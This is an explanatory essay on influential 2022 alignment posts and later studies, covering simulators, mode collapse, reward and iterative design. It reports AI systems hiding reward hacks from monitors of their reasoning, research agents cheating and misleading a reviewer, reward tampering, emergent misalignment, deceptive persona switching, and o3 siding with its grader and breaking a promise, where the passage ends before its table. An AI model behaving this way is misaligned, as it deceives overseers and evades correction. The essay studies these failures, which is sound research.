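# Simulators, shards and interpretability in the leading Alignment Forum posts of 2022

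## What the 2022 posts were, and when trial and error fails

The Alignment Forum is a website where researchers publish work on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what their developers and users want. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, an older and broader discussion site founded in 2009 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. In 2022 a group of posts on the two sites proposed new ways to think about trained AI systems and to find out what happens inside them. One of them, John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), addresses the broader question of which dangers from AI deserve the most work.

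Much earlier writing on advanced AI pictured an agent with one goal that compares possible plans and chooses the one that best achieves it. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that such an agent would tend to gather resources and resist shutdown whatever its goal, because more resources help with almost any goal and a machine that is switched off achieves nothing. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine that makes paper clips and turns everything within reach into them. But by 2022, the most capable general AI systems were language models. Nobody had written a goal into them, and their developers poorly understood what the training process had produced.

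### Training a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of text. The network takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this many times produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, a base model may answer it or add more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet.

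Fine-tuning is further training of a base model, for example on good replies to instructions. Much of it uses reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model produces an output, some procedure scores it with a number called the reward, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model trained to predict how people would rate an output.

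The weights stay fixed while a finished model runs. The activations, which are the numbers the model computes on the way from input to output, change from one input to the next. Anyone with access to the model can record all the activations, but working out what they mean is much harder.

### The LessWrong vote

LessWrong's users hold a yearly vote on the posts of an earlier year. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024), they published 5,330 posts in 2022. Of these, 363 received the two preliminary votes needed to enter the review phase, and 168 of those reached the final vote by receiving a review. Each voter had 500 points and could use 1 to mark a post as good, 4 to mark it as important or 9 to mark it as extremely important. The final vote gave 161 posts a positive score. The published list counts from 0, so the places below are one higher than the numbers printed there.

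| Place | Post | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | *Reward is not the optimization target* | Whether RL produces agents that want reward |
| 15th | *Simulators* | Base models as predictors that can produce many characters |
| 26th | *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* | When trial and error stops working |
| 31st | *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* | How a small network comes to learn a general rule |
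| 34th | *Causal Scrubbing* | A test for explanations of what a network computes |
| 40th | *Just Retarget The Search* | Giving a network's internal search a new target |
| 49th | *The shard theory of human values* | Values as influences that past reward built |
| 50th | Companion post to a paper by Burns and colleagues | Reading what a model knows from its activations |
| 97th | *Mysteries of mode collapse* | Models that concentrate on a few outputs |

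The vote covered all of LessWrong, so these posts competed with others on sleep, nuclear power and activated charcoal as a hangover cure. It took place more than a year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when voters knew things about language models that most of the writers had not. The results show what voters valued, not what is true. First place went to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and third place to a post that disputes a good part of it.

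### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth's first premise, which is hard to dispute, is that engineers build something, watch what goes wrong, change the design and try again. His second is that where this loop works on AI alignment, it is probably enough, because people who can see a problem and try again will fix it, or at least avoid making it worse. The worlds in which AI kills everyone are therefore mostly worlds in which the loop fails. He concludes that anyone who wants to lower the risk of extinction should mostly work on those worlds.

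As an invented example, suppose the loop fails with probability 20%, and catastrophe follows half the time when it fails but only 2% of the time when it works. The total risk is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 11.6%, and about 86% of it comes from the 20% of worlds where the loop fails. The result depends heavily on the 2%. If competing companies often saw a problem and released the system anyway, catastrophe would be common even where the problems were visible, and the second premise would fail. The calculation also leaves out how much good a year of work does in each kind of world, and the danger may be concentrated in worlds where hardly anything helps.

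Two ways for trial and error to fail were already familiar in 2022. In a fast takeoff, AI capabilities jump suddenly, and the first system after the jump has to be right on the first try. In deceptive inner misalignment, a system has aims of its own and behaves well to deceive its developers, so testing does not reveal those aims. One commenter thought the focus on fast takeoff missed the point, since the real problem is a catastrophe that nobody can reverse. The commenter argued that speed only determines the number of tries. A sudden jump leaves none, while a gradual rise in a competitive world leaves a limited number, and the problem keeps changing as systems grow more capable. Wentworth agreed and explained that he had listed the two most common framings, not necessarily the best ones.

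Most of the post concerns failures that require neither a sudden jump in capability nor a deceptive AI. In these cases, developers may have plenty of chances to try again but not know that they should. Wentworth's first example is a software executive who pays programmers for every change that reduces the error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop reporting errors, so the software fails silently and customers are no better off. He argues that RLHF has the same structure because people reward whatever looks good to them. In one real case, a network learned to hold a robot hand in front of a ball, which made a human observer believe the hand had grasped it. This can happen without anyone intending it, even when the system is quite weak, because raters systematically overlook some mistakes and training favors outputs that contain them. Wentworth calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" because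 it fixes some problems in the short run and makes the remaining ones harder to see.

Wentworth raises the objection that organizations have always hidden problems in this way, and humanity is still here. He answers that disasters often do reveal the hidden problems, but that with twentieth-century capabilities it was hard for any disaster to kill everyone.

Sometimes people fail to ask the right question, even though nobody is hiding anything. Wentworth imagines someone who asks a future language model for a cheap fusion generator, builds it, finds that it works and publishes the plans. The builder never asked whether the design could be turned into a bomb, and nothing prompted the model to mention it. Wentworth argues against relying on an AI to suggest the questions, using the example of a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder by a process that involves a dung heap. One adviser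 warns that the powder will explode, and another that the ritual lets the enemy see from afar. The lord lacks the background knowledge to tell which of them is right.

A commenter noticed that this second story makes the first almost unnecessary, because asking the right question does not help people who cannot check an AI's reasons for calling a design safe. Wentworth replied that the remedy fails for several independent reasons. He added that acting on malicious advice even once could break the loop for good, a reason the post had left out.

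Other failures take too long to appear for trial and error to catch them. Leaded gasoline made engines run more smoothly, but its harm to human minds became clear only after decades of large-scale use, which no laboratory test could have reproduced. Trial and error also fails people who know little about software when they choose engineers, because they cannot easily tell good ones from bad ones.

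The last failure, which Wentworth considers the most fundamental, comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Someone can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and count which ones work, but has no comparable way to measure success at helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for her. Trial and error improves whatever people can measure quickly, such as reported crime or reported satisfaction, and over time the measure diverges from what they cared about.

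### Where critics attacked it

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected to dividing worlds into those where the loop works and those where it fails. In the comments he proposed a scale of how well iteration works, with humanity surviving above some threshold. In his view, research on RLHF pushes us up the scale until it stops helping, and whether it can push us far enough is an open question. Ngo leaned towards yes, provided developers do not overuse RLHF.

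Wentworth answered that the problems RLHF can fix will get fixed anyway, because customers complain, companies hire testers, and engineers collect the bad cases and train them away. In his view, an alignment researcher who works on RLHF makes a difference only if this ordinary effort falls just short and a little more of it would be enough. He thought such worlds rare enough to ignore: "We are unlikely to hit/miss by a little bit". Ngo thought intermediate cases were more likely. He described some worlds where RLHF works only because people studied it for years in advance, and others where it fails but failures found early lead to better techniques.

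Later in the exchange, Wentworth said he puts the probability that iteration fails to align artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) close to 1. He had presented the two-worlds version instead because it requires fewer assumptions. Ngo pointed out that Christiano, on whom Wentworth relies here, considers the measurement problem far less decisive. Ngo's case is the stronger one on this point. The claim that danger is concentrated where iteration fails is plausible on modest assumptions. The further claim that research on RLHF has no value holds only if the middle of the scale is nearly empty, which the post supports with analogies and intuition.

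Another commenter disputed the conclusion. If researchers give up on human ratings and try to write down exactly what people want, they will still get some cases wrong, see what happens and revise. That is also iteration, and it gives a capable system the same opportunities to exploit the errors and hide that it is doing so. So the argument cannot favor one method over another merely because one of them is iterative. The important difference is whether a method lets people see its mistakes in time. Research into networks' internals is appealing partly because it might make hidden problems visible, so that people could then fix them by trial and error.

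The first system able to cause an irreversible catastrophe has to be safe the first time, almost by definition. This is easy to confuse with the much stronger claim that nothing people learn from earlier systems will help them with that one. Defenders of careful iteration need only deny the stronger claim. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) starts from a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in situations like those in its training, and explores whether developers could iterate from there to one that accepts correction everywhere. Its author does not sound confident, and still expects an attempt to build a superintelligence of this kind to fail.

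### Two cases from 2026

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) explains that this text has greatly helped safety researchers, who can read it to check on the model. It works rather like the executive's dashboard. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that recreated the executive's bonus scheme. In that run, a penalty for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that score well without doing the task as intended, accidentally reached the model's written reasoning.

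The figures come from a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) reproduced on LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

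If the 26% measures growth in the shortcuts themselves, which is a rough reading, then every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. The shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to about 80. Anyone counting suspicious words would have reported a large improvement.

This is very close to what Wentworth predicted for organizations that train away the problems they can see. It is weaker evidence about RLHF, since the penalty applied to reasoning rather than to outputs that people had rated. The run was also small and was not part of a production model. Similar incentives can arise outside Google. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that training can favor treating a rule as an obstacle when a monitor misses some violations and breaking the rule still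 earns more reward on average after penalties.

But the loop did not break altogether. Google could examine the solutions as well as the reasoning, so it found the discrepancy when it analyzed the run to estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning. Even at the end, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. Misbehavior that leaves no trace in the finished solution would have been more dangerous, because the falling word count would then have been the only evidence.

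Visible problems look far easier to solve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents carry out the whole trial-and-error process for ten failures that existing benchmarks (standard tests with a score) measure, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. One trial took about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a run could last 48 hours. The agents were scored on how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed on each of three to five benchmarks. The score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero.

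The agents made progress on all ten failures. To check whether they had merely learned to score well on the tests, Chen and colleagues hid one more benchmark per failure from them, and the top method beat the untrained model on every one. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly to open-ended audits in which the tested model faced several rounds of adversarial scenarios. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method. The agents' best method, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching, did better on all seven failures for which the researchers submitted ideas. The paper acknowledges that this comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

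These results support the second premise of Wentworth's argument about as well as an experiment on small models can. Iteration works where people can measure a problem and try again cheaply, even when AI agents do the iterating at about $4 an hour. The results also give some support to his advice, since human effort is worth more on problems that such agents cannot solve. Yet the list of ten includes deception, and somebody found a way to measure it, though only in one form, where a model under pressure states something it knows to be false. Hidden problems can thus become visible, which fits Ngo's scale better than a division into two kinds of world.

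When the agents optimized a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. A monitor also confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most were agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. None of these became a reported method, though the monitor may have missed others. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only during days of independent work, because each trial takes so long. The agents also have nothing to optimize if no benchmark covers a failure.

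## Language models as simulators, and how fine-tuning narrows them

To look for hidden problems in an AI system, you need some idea of what kind of system it is. The ideas available in 2022 fitted language models badly, and *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus, offered a new one. The post is about base models, which learn only to predict the next token of existing text.

A base model produces text one token at a time. The software around it draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then predicts again from the longer text. Suppose the text so far is "The detective opened the", and the model gives "door" 50%, "letter" 20% and "safe" 5%. Drawing "letter" leads to quite a different story from drawing "safe", so repeated runs from the same opening may produce different stories.

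### The law and the things that obey it

In the post, janus compares the model to a law of physics. The same law governs rocks, storms and people, which differ enormously, and some of them have goals. The model is the simulator, and the characters and processes in its text are simulacra. A detective in a generated story may want to catch a thief who wants to escape, but the same network generates both characters, so asking whether the model wants the thief caught confuses the simulator with one of its simulacra.

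This distinction matters for testing because, janus argues, people mistakenly treat one bad answer as a measure of what a network can do. That is like blaming the laws of physics for a student's failed exam because those laws moved the student's pen. A different prompt (the text a user supplies) may bring out a more capable character. In one result that janus cites, reordering the examples in a prompt raised benchmark accuracy by up to 30%.

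Bostrom and others had already sorted hypothetical AI systems into types, and machine learning researchers had the term "behavior cloning", but janus found none of these labels satisfactory.

| Label | Meaning | Why it does not fit a base model |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Acts to achieve a goal | The same model writes characters with opposite goals |
| Oracle | Gives true answers | Training favors likely text, including people's mistakes |
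| Genie | Carries out commands | Obeying instructions is only one of many patterns in human text |
| Tool | Does one specific task | Pretraining does not aim at any particular task |
| Behavior cloning | Copies a demonstrator | The model can continue situations that appear nowhere in its training text |

"Simulators" proposes the *prediction orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power. If agents are predictable in principle, this follows from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Better prediction therefore need not make the simulated agents more skillful. For example, a model that gets better at predicting a bad chess player will reproduce that player's blunders more accurately.

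### Why prediction gives no reason to interfere

An agent that cared about accurate predictions would have the dangerous tendencies that Yudkowsky and Bostrom described. It might try to make text more predictable, improve itself and resist shutdown. But janus argues that pretraining gives a model no reason to become such an agent, because the training text already exists and the model's predictions don't change it. A prediction therefore can't improve the model's later scores by making the rest of the text easier to predict.

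Other training methods do create this incentive. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. One GAN that janus mentions always drew anime characters with their hands hidden. Hands are hard to draw, and the first network controlled the images the second one received, so leaving hands out was an easy way to make its images harder to tell from real ones.

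A model also scores best in pretraining when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose "yes" follows a passage 60% of the time and "no" 40%. With natural logarithms, a model that gives "yes" 60% has an average penalty of 0.67, while one that gives it 99% has an average penalty of 1.85. The output of a good base model should therefore be about as varied as its training text.

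This argument assumes, as janus acknowledges, that the network is really aligned to the prediction objective. Training selects networks that predict well, but a network might do so because good predictions serve some other aim it has acquired. Janus left open how to test for this. A smaller complication is that the computation at one token also helps predict later ones, so training favors preparing for later text, though still not altering it. The argument also applies only to pretraining. RL scores text that the model itself produced, so an early word can be reinforced for its effect on text many words later.

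### The dispute over what the model simulates

A later review on LessWrong called the post's core thesis wrong. The review builds on Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* and uses the example of a hash, a short string that a computer can easily calculate from a text but that is practically impossible to turn back into the text. If a web page shows a hash followed by its text, the person who made the page started with the text, calculated the hash and put it first. A model that predicts the page from beginning to end has to recover the text from the hash. Replaying the writer's thoughts wouldn't help, because the writer never had to do this.

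The reviewer inferred that predicting text must involve a lot of ordinary problem-solving. Even human actors do more than simulate their characters. They also think about the historical period and which scenes will be hard to perform.

Defenders replied that the model simulates how the text evolves, not the real world behind it. In this view, the text so far is the state of a small world, each added token is one step of time, and the network is the rule that takes each state to the next. The post makes almost no claim about how the network calculates that step, which is a separate question.

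The reviewer then asked what such a modest idea could predict, since the game-playing program AlphaZero also steps through a game move by move. One defender answered that AlphaZero cannot continue chess champion Magnus Carlsen's half-finished game in his style, because its training favors moves that win. Another offered the rule of thumb that a base model will continue a text the way the process most likely to have produced it would. This is a reasonable first guess, but it fails when the continuation requires abilities the model lacks.

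The defenders read the post more accurately, but the reviewer was right to worry about how people used it. Some had wrongly used it to argue that language models cannot outperform humans because they only simulate them, or that making the models larger carries almost no risk. The post itself says that a predictor can surpass everyone it learned from, and the hash example shows that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it.

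### Are bugs real?

In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which was fine-tuned to follow instructions. The base model continued the question "are bugs real?" in many different ways. The fine-tuned model almost always replied that there is no one answer, and it often gave individual tokens a probability above 99%. janus called this narrowing mode collapse, a term borrowed from research on GANs.

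When janus asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probabilities fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The fine-tuned model strongly preferred 97. People also choose random numbers unevenly, so the model could have been imitating a person well. To rule that out, janus tried prompts in which the number came from a fair die, and the model still favored some numbers. A prompt that imitated a Python session did produce a fairly even spread.

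Some endings reappeared even after janus changed the text before them. In one test, janus rewrote the second sentence of an answer to say that some people believe in bugs because they mistake shadows for substance. The model continued sensibly, then finished with the same sentence as before, that individuals must decide for themselves whether bugs are real. Christiano told janus about a more extreme case at OpenAI, where researchers had pushed a model too far towards positive sentiment. Whatever story they gave it, the continuation ended up at a wedding party.

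Raising the temperature, which makes the software draw unlikely tokens more often, was a poor remedy in janus's tests, where a temperature of 1.4 made little difference and 1.9 soon produced word salad. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If two tokens have probabilities of 99% and 1%, a temperature of 1.4 lowers the first only to about 96%, and 1.9 only to about 92%. But real models have thousands of unsuitable tokens, which all become more likely together. If 10,000 of them shared the remaining 1% equally, a temperature of 1.9 would raise their combined probability to about 87%.

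### The wrong suspect

Janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, but later learned that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF. OpenAI had fine-tuned it on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. In a correction, janus apologized for spreading the mistake and was amazed that dozens of people had discussed the model for months without objecting. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly, because the highly rated outputs came from earlier models whose training OpenAI had not fully described.

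A 2023 follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, added text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The preference for 97 disappeared, and across several prompts the base model was not consistently more varied than the others. The comparison measured variety by entropy, which is high when probability is spread across many tokens. Commenters objected that entropy at a single token can miss the problem, since a model can choose each word unpredictably and still end every story with a wedding. One commenter had found text-davinci-003 much worse than 002 at varying its poetry.

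Another reply defended the narrowing, arguing that if a model puts 80% probability on a statement being true, a good assistant should answer "probably" every time, not "yes" in 80% of conversations and "no" in the rest. This is convincing for factual questions, but it does not justify the model's preference for 97 when asked for a random number. The same commenter suggested that this preference arises because the reward model scores each answer on its own, so it cannot reward variety across many answers.

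Another commenter connected the narrowing to simulation. A base model has to infer which of many possible writers produced the text so far. Fine-tuning largely fixes the writer in advance, because the approved answers all seem to come from one cautious, obliging writer. This removes uncertainty about the writer but can leave uncertainty about a computer's random number. That would explain the Python result, but it explains the loaded die less well.

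### Measuring the loss

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to human taste. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness and found that people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. As a measure of typicality they used the probability that a base model gives to an answer, p_base. They then wrote the reward as

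r = r_true + α log p_base,

where r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Their estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 with two different base models, where unbiased raters would give zero.

RLHF usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. With that penalty, the ideal result of training gives each answer a probability proportional to

p_base^γ × exp(r_true/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

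Among equally good answers, only the first factor matters, and any positive α makes γ greater than 1. If the base model gives two equally good jokes probabilities of 60% and 40%, a γ of 5 raises the more likely joke to about 88%. Training on even a perfect reward model of these raters would therefore narrow the output. The theory explains why a chatbot keeps telling the most familiar joke, but not why text-davinci-002 output 97, since the probabilities it gave to numbers seemed unrelated to the base model's.

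The remedy in *Verbalized Sampling* is to ask for several answers together with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request. Most of the benefit may come from asking for several answers at once. On jokes, the diversity score was 30.0 for direct requests, 58.8 for a plain list of five and 62.5 for a list with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found the method no better overall than asking for all the answers.

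*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines when the variety disappears in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The paper measures how much 16 outputs per prompt differ in meaning, on 15 tasks. The table gives the average changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Training on example answers | Training on pairs of better and worse answers | RL | Diversity left |
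|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons in writing first | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero, which skips the first two stages | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Think lost more than Instruct at the first stage, probably because its examples came from only two other models while Instruct's came from a wider range. The comparison is confounded, though, because Instruct started from the Think model produced by that stage. RL alone did little damage, but four of the six RL-Zero models were trained on mathematics or code, so the result does not rule out damage from RLHF.

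Some of the variety lost in fine-tuning consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the decline in variety remained on one programming task and 83% on a test of following instructions. The fine-tuned models' stories were much more alike than the base model's, but an AI judge preferred them more than 97% of the time.

Fine-tuning does not always narrow a model's output. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), training on example answers can bring the variety of a model's output closer to that of the target text, increasing or reducing it depending on the model and the data. The narrowing that janus noticed is real and common, but it has no single cause, and RLHF was wrongly blamed for it in text-davinci-002.

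### The Assistant as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop the simulator idea into an account of chatbots. They propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that fine-tuning then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A chatbot's users mostly interact with this character. The researchers do not claim that their ideas are original, and they credit janus among others.

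On this view, every training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, and training on an answer strengthens the kinds of character who would give it. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes broad misbehavior. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. On this view, the two behaviors are connected because someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most people to be malicious.

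The same reasoning explains why inoculation prompting works. This remedy keeps the insecure code in the training data but rewrites the requests to ask for it explicitly, and the model then does not become broadly misaligned. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Assistant has a 5% chance of being malicious at the start. A malicious Assistant would put insecure code in half its answers, and a well-meaning one in 1%. By Bayes' rule, a single insecure answer raises the probability of malice to about 72%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both kinds of Assistant would probably have supplied it, so the probability would stay near 5%.

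Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in the activations that grew stronger in misaligned versions of the model. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it artificially produced more misbehavior, and weakening it produced less. This supports the explanation better than the behavior alone does, because researchers had observed the behavior before they fitted the explanation to it.

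### Is there anything behind the character?

The persona selection model leaves open whether the network has any agency beyond the Assistant. On one view, the network is an alien creature, or "shoggoth", that wears the Assistant as a mask and could drop it to pursue its own aims. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims at all.

Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, a simple mechanism that switches between characters. If developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to simulate Alice, who knows the results and lies. It could instead learn to switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob is honest, but the system as a whole still deceives its users, and checking each character's honesty would not reveal the deception.

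How fine-tuned models behave outside their usual chat format is evidence against a strong version of the alien picture. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a bare request for a poem about cats, it continued with the formatting code of a notebook file, much as a base model might. But another experiment is evidence against the idea that fine-tuned models are still pure predictors. Researchers wrote a user's message telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it would get a harmless probability exercise if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it came up tails. They cut the message off just before the result and let the model finish it. The model gave "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many variants, the base model typically stayed around 50%.

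The Assistant's preferences affected the coin flip even though the Assistant was not speaking in that passage. Its traits may have carried over into other text, or the network itself may have acquired similar preferences. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

More RL could make the persona selection model less accurate. RL can produce goal-directed behavior without characters to draw on, as it did when networks with random starting weights learned chess and Go without human examples. Marks and colleagues expect a pretrained network to reuse its characters where it can, because that is an easier way to fit the training, but they accept that much larger amounts of RL might build something new. Based on impressions from working with Claude rather than measurements, they did not find the persona selection model less useful during 2025, when fine-tuning grew substantially. Anthropic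 is confident that it describes an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that it is complete or will continue to hold.

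## What reward and training build inside an agent

If large amounts of RL do build something new inside a network, it may not be an agent that wants reward, as Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). A standard textbook describes RL as learning to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", and many people expected a clever enough agent to adopt that aim as its own. Turner had believed something like this through a doctorate on RL theory.

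Turner claims that trained agents will not come to value their reward signal above everything else. Such an agent would be a reward optimizer, which he defines as one that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one of them. He also claims that reward is a tool for shaping behavior, and that people are wrong to treat it as a measure of how good an outcome is.

### The robot and the button

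The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, changes the weights after each action as follows:

θ ← θ + η · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

θ stands for the weights, and π(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to action a in situation s. The term after R is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The reward R and the step size η only scale this move, and a negative R reverses it. The network need not receive R as an input.

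Suppose a robot picks up a piece of trash with probability 20% and otherwise drives past. In the simplest case, with one adjustable score per action and a learning rate of η = 1, a single reward of 1 for picking it up raises that probability to about 55%. An action the robot never tries gets no such boost, however much reward it would have earned.

In Turner's example, a person presses a button to deliver reward whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The computations active at that moment are mostly about trash, so those grow stronger. Later the robot learns that the button causes these changes. It could press the button itself, but nothing in its past has given it a motive to. If it can reason about itself, it may foresee that pressing the button would make it stop putting trash away, and avoid the button for that reason. An agent with no interest in reward can still be dangerous. Turner's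 collaborator Quintin Pope added that such a robot would probably want to control the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values.

Turner accepts that if the robot hits the button by accident early in training, this would reinforce button-pressing. He recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the consequences. That is sensible advice for a robot, but it shows how much the argument depends on what an agent happens to try.

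His claim about the meaning of reward is easier to accept. A trainer might reward the robot for merely approaching trash, to get learning started, without thinking that standing near trash is worth anything.

### Doesn't training select for reward?

Turner argues that although training keeps whatever scores well, it need not favor agents that try to score well. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people who care mainly about genetic fitness. And if a robot earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally strongly for reaching goals, reaching red things and seeking reward.

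This argument shows that selection need not produce agents that optimize for reward, but it gives no reason to expect any other particular result. It also assumes that maximizing reward and doing the task coincide throughout training. If the grader makes mistakes that an agent can exploit, an agent that aims to satisfy the grader scores higher than one that aims to do the task, so selection favors the first. People usually don't sacrifice everything else for pleasure, but one commenter doubted that this shows much about what RL produces, because human brains don't seem to be pure RL systems.

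AlphaZero fits the argument badly. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations and favors those its network rates as likely wins, the outcome its training rewards. Its designers wrote this search to pursue predicted reward. In September 2023 Turner added a note that the post addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, in which designers don't give the agent a model of the world to plan with. This narrowed the post's scope substantially, since it had suggested that its main lessons apply more generally. AlphaZero still can't plan to tamper with its score, because its search contains only legal moves. A planner whose model of the world included the computer that stores its score would not have this limitation.

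### What Turner took back

When language models began to cheat on programming tests, readers asked Turner whether this refuted his post. He answered that "reward hacking" covers two behaviors. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program. In reward optimization, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the code that computes the signal. Turner had argued only against expecting reward optimization. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards altering its own reward function, he counts 8 cases of reward optimization in 33,000 trials, or about 0.02%.

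That is good evidence that tampering is rare, but it doesn't show much about motives, since a model could want reward and pursue it without touching the reward function. Turner acknowledges that nobody had a reliable test for whether a model wants reward.

In 2022 Turner argued that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training to become an agent's main goal, and that an agent has learned nothing about reward by then. He has since withdrawn this argument, because language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before RL begins. RL can then reinforce any thoughts they have about reward. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, though he still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously.

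To prove him wrong, a published result would have to show a system that, in diverse settings, chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward more than 70% of the time. The preference would have to come from ordinary RL, without instructions or demonstrations that teach it. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

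This last condition is stricter than the 2022 definition, under which an agent could be a reward optimizer without representing reward at all. A model that reliably faked its way through tests would arguably have met the old definition but would not meet the new test.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that seeks its grader's approval behaves the same as one that seeks to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI testing organization Apollo Research, separate these motives by changing what the model believes. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

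The model learns the grader's preferences through fine-tuning on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In these documents, for example, OpenAI's code grader favors one of two equivalent ways to build a list in Python. The prompt leaves the preferences out because a capable model may disbelieve them or recognize a test. The documents never show an AI acting on the preferences, so the model has no such behavior to copy.

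In early trials, models that learned the grader's taste often inferred that users shared it, which made the results impossible to interpret. The final design therefore sets the grader against another authority and trains two copies of the model on opposite accounts. If G is the grader, D the other authority, f a coding style and ¬f its alternative, the measure is

R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f),

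where R is how often the model uses style f. A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader. For averages across tasks, the researchers convert the rates to log-odds, which keeps differences near 0% and 100% from disappearing.

They first tried this on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it mostly identified the right authority. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

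Højmark and colleagues then examined four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a single RL run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented EU law. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was between two of these other authorities. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the results were mixed on the other two.

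In a more troubling version, the documents were about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then could not finish its programming task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

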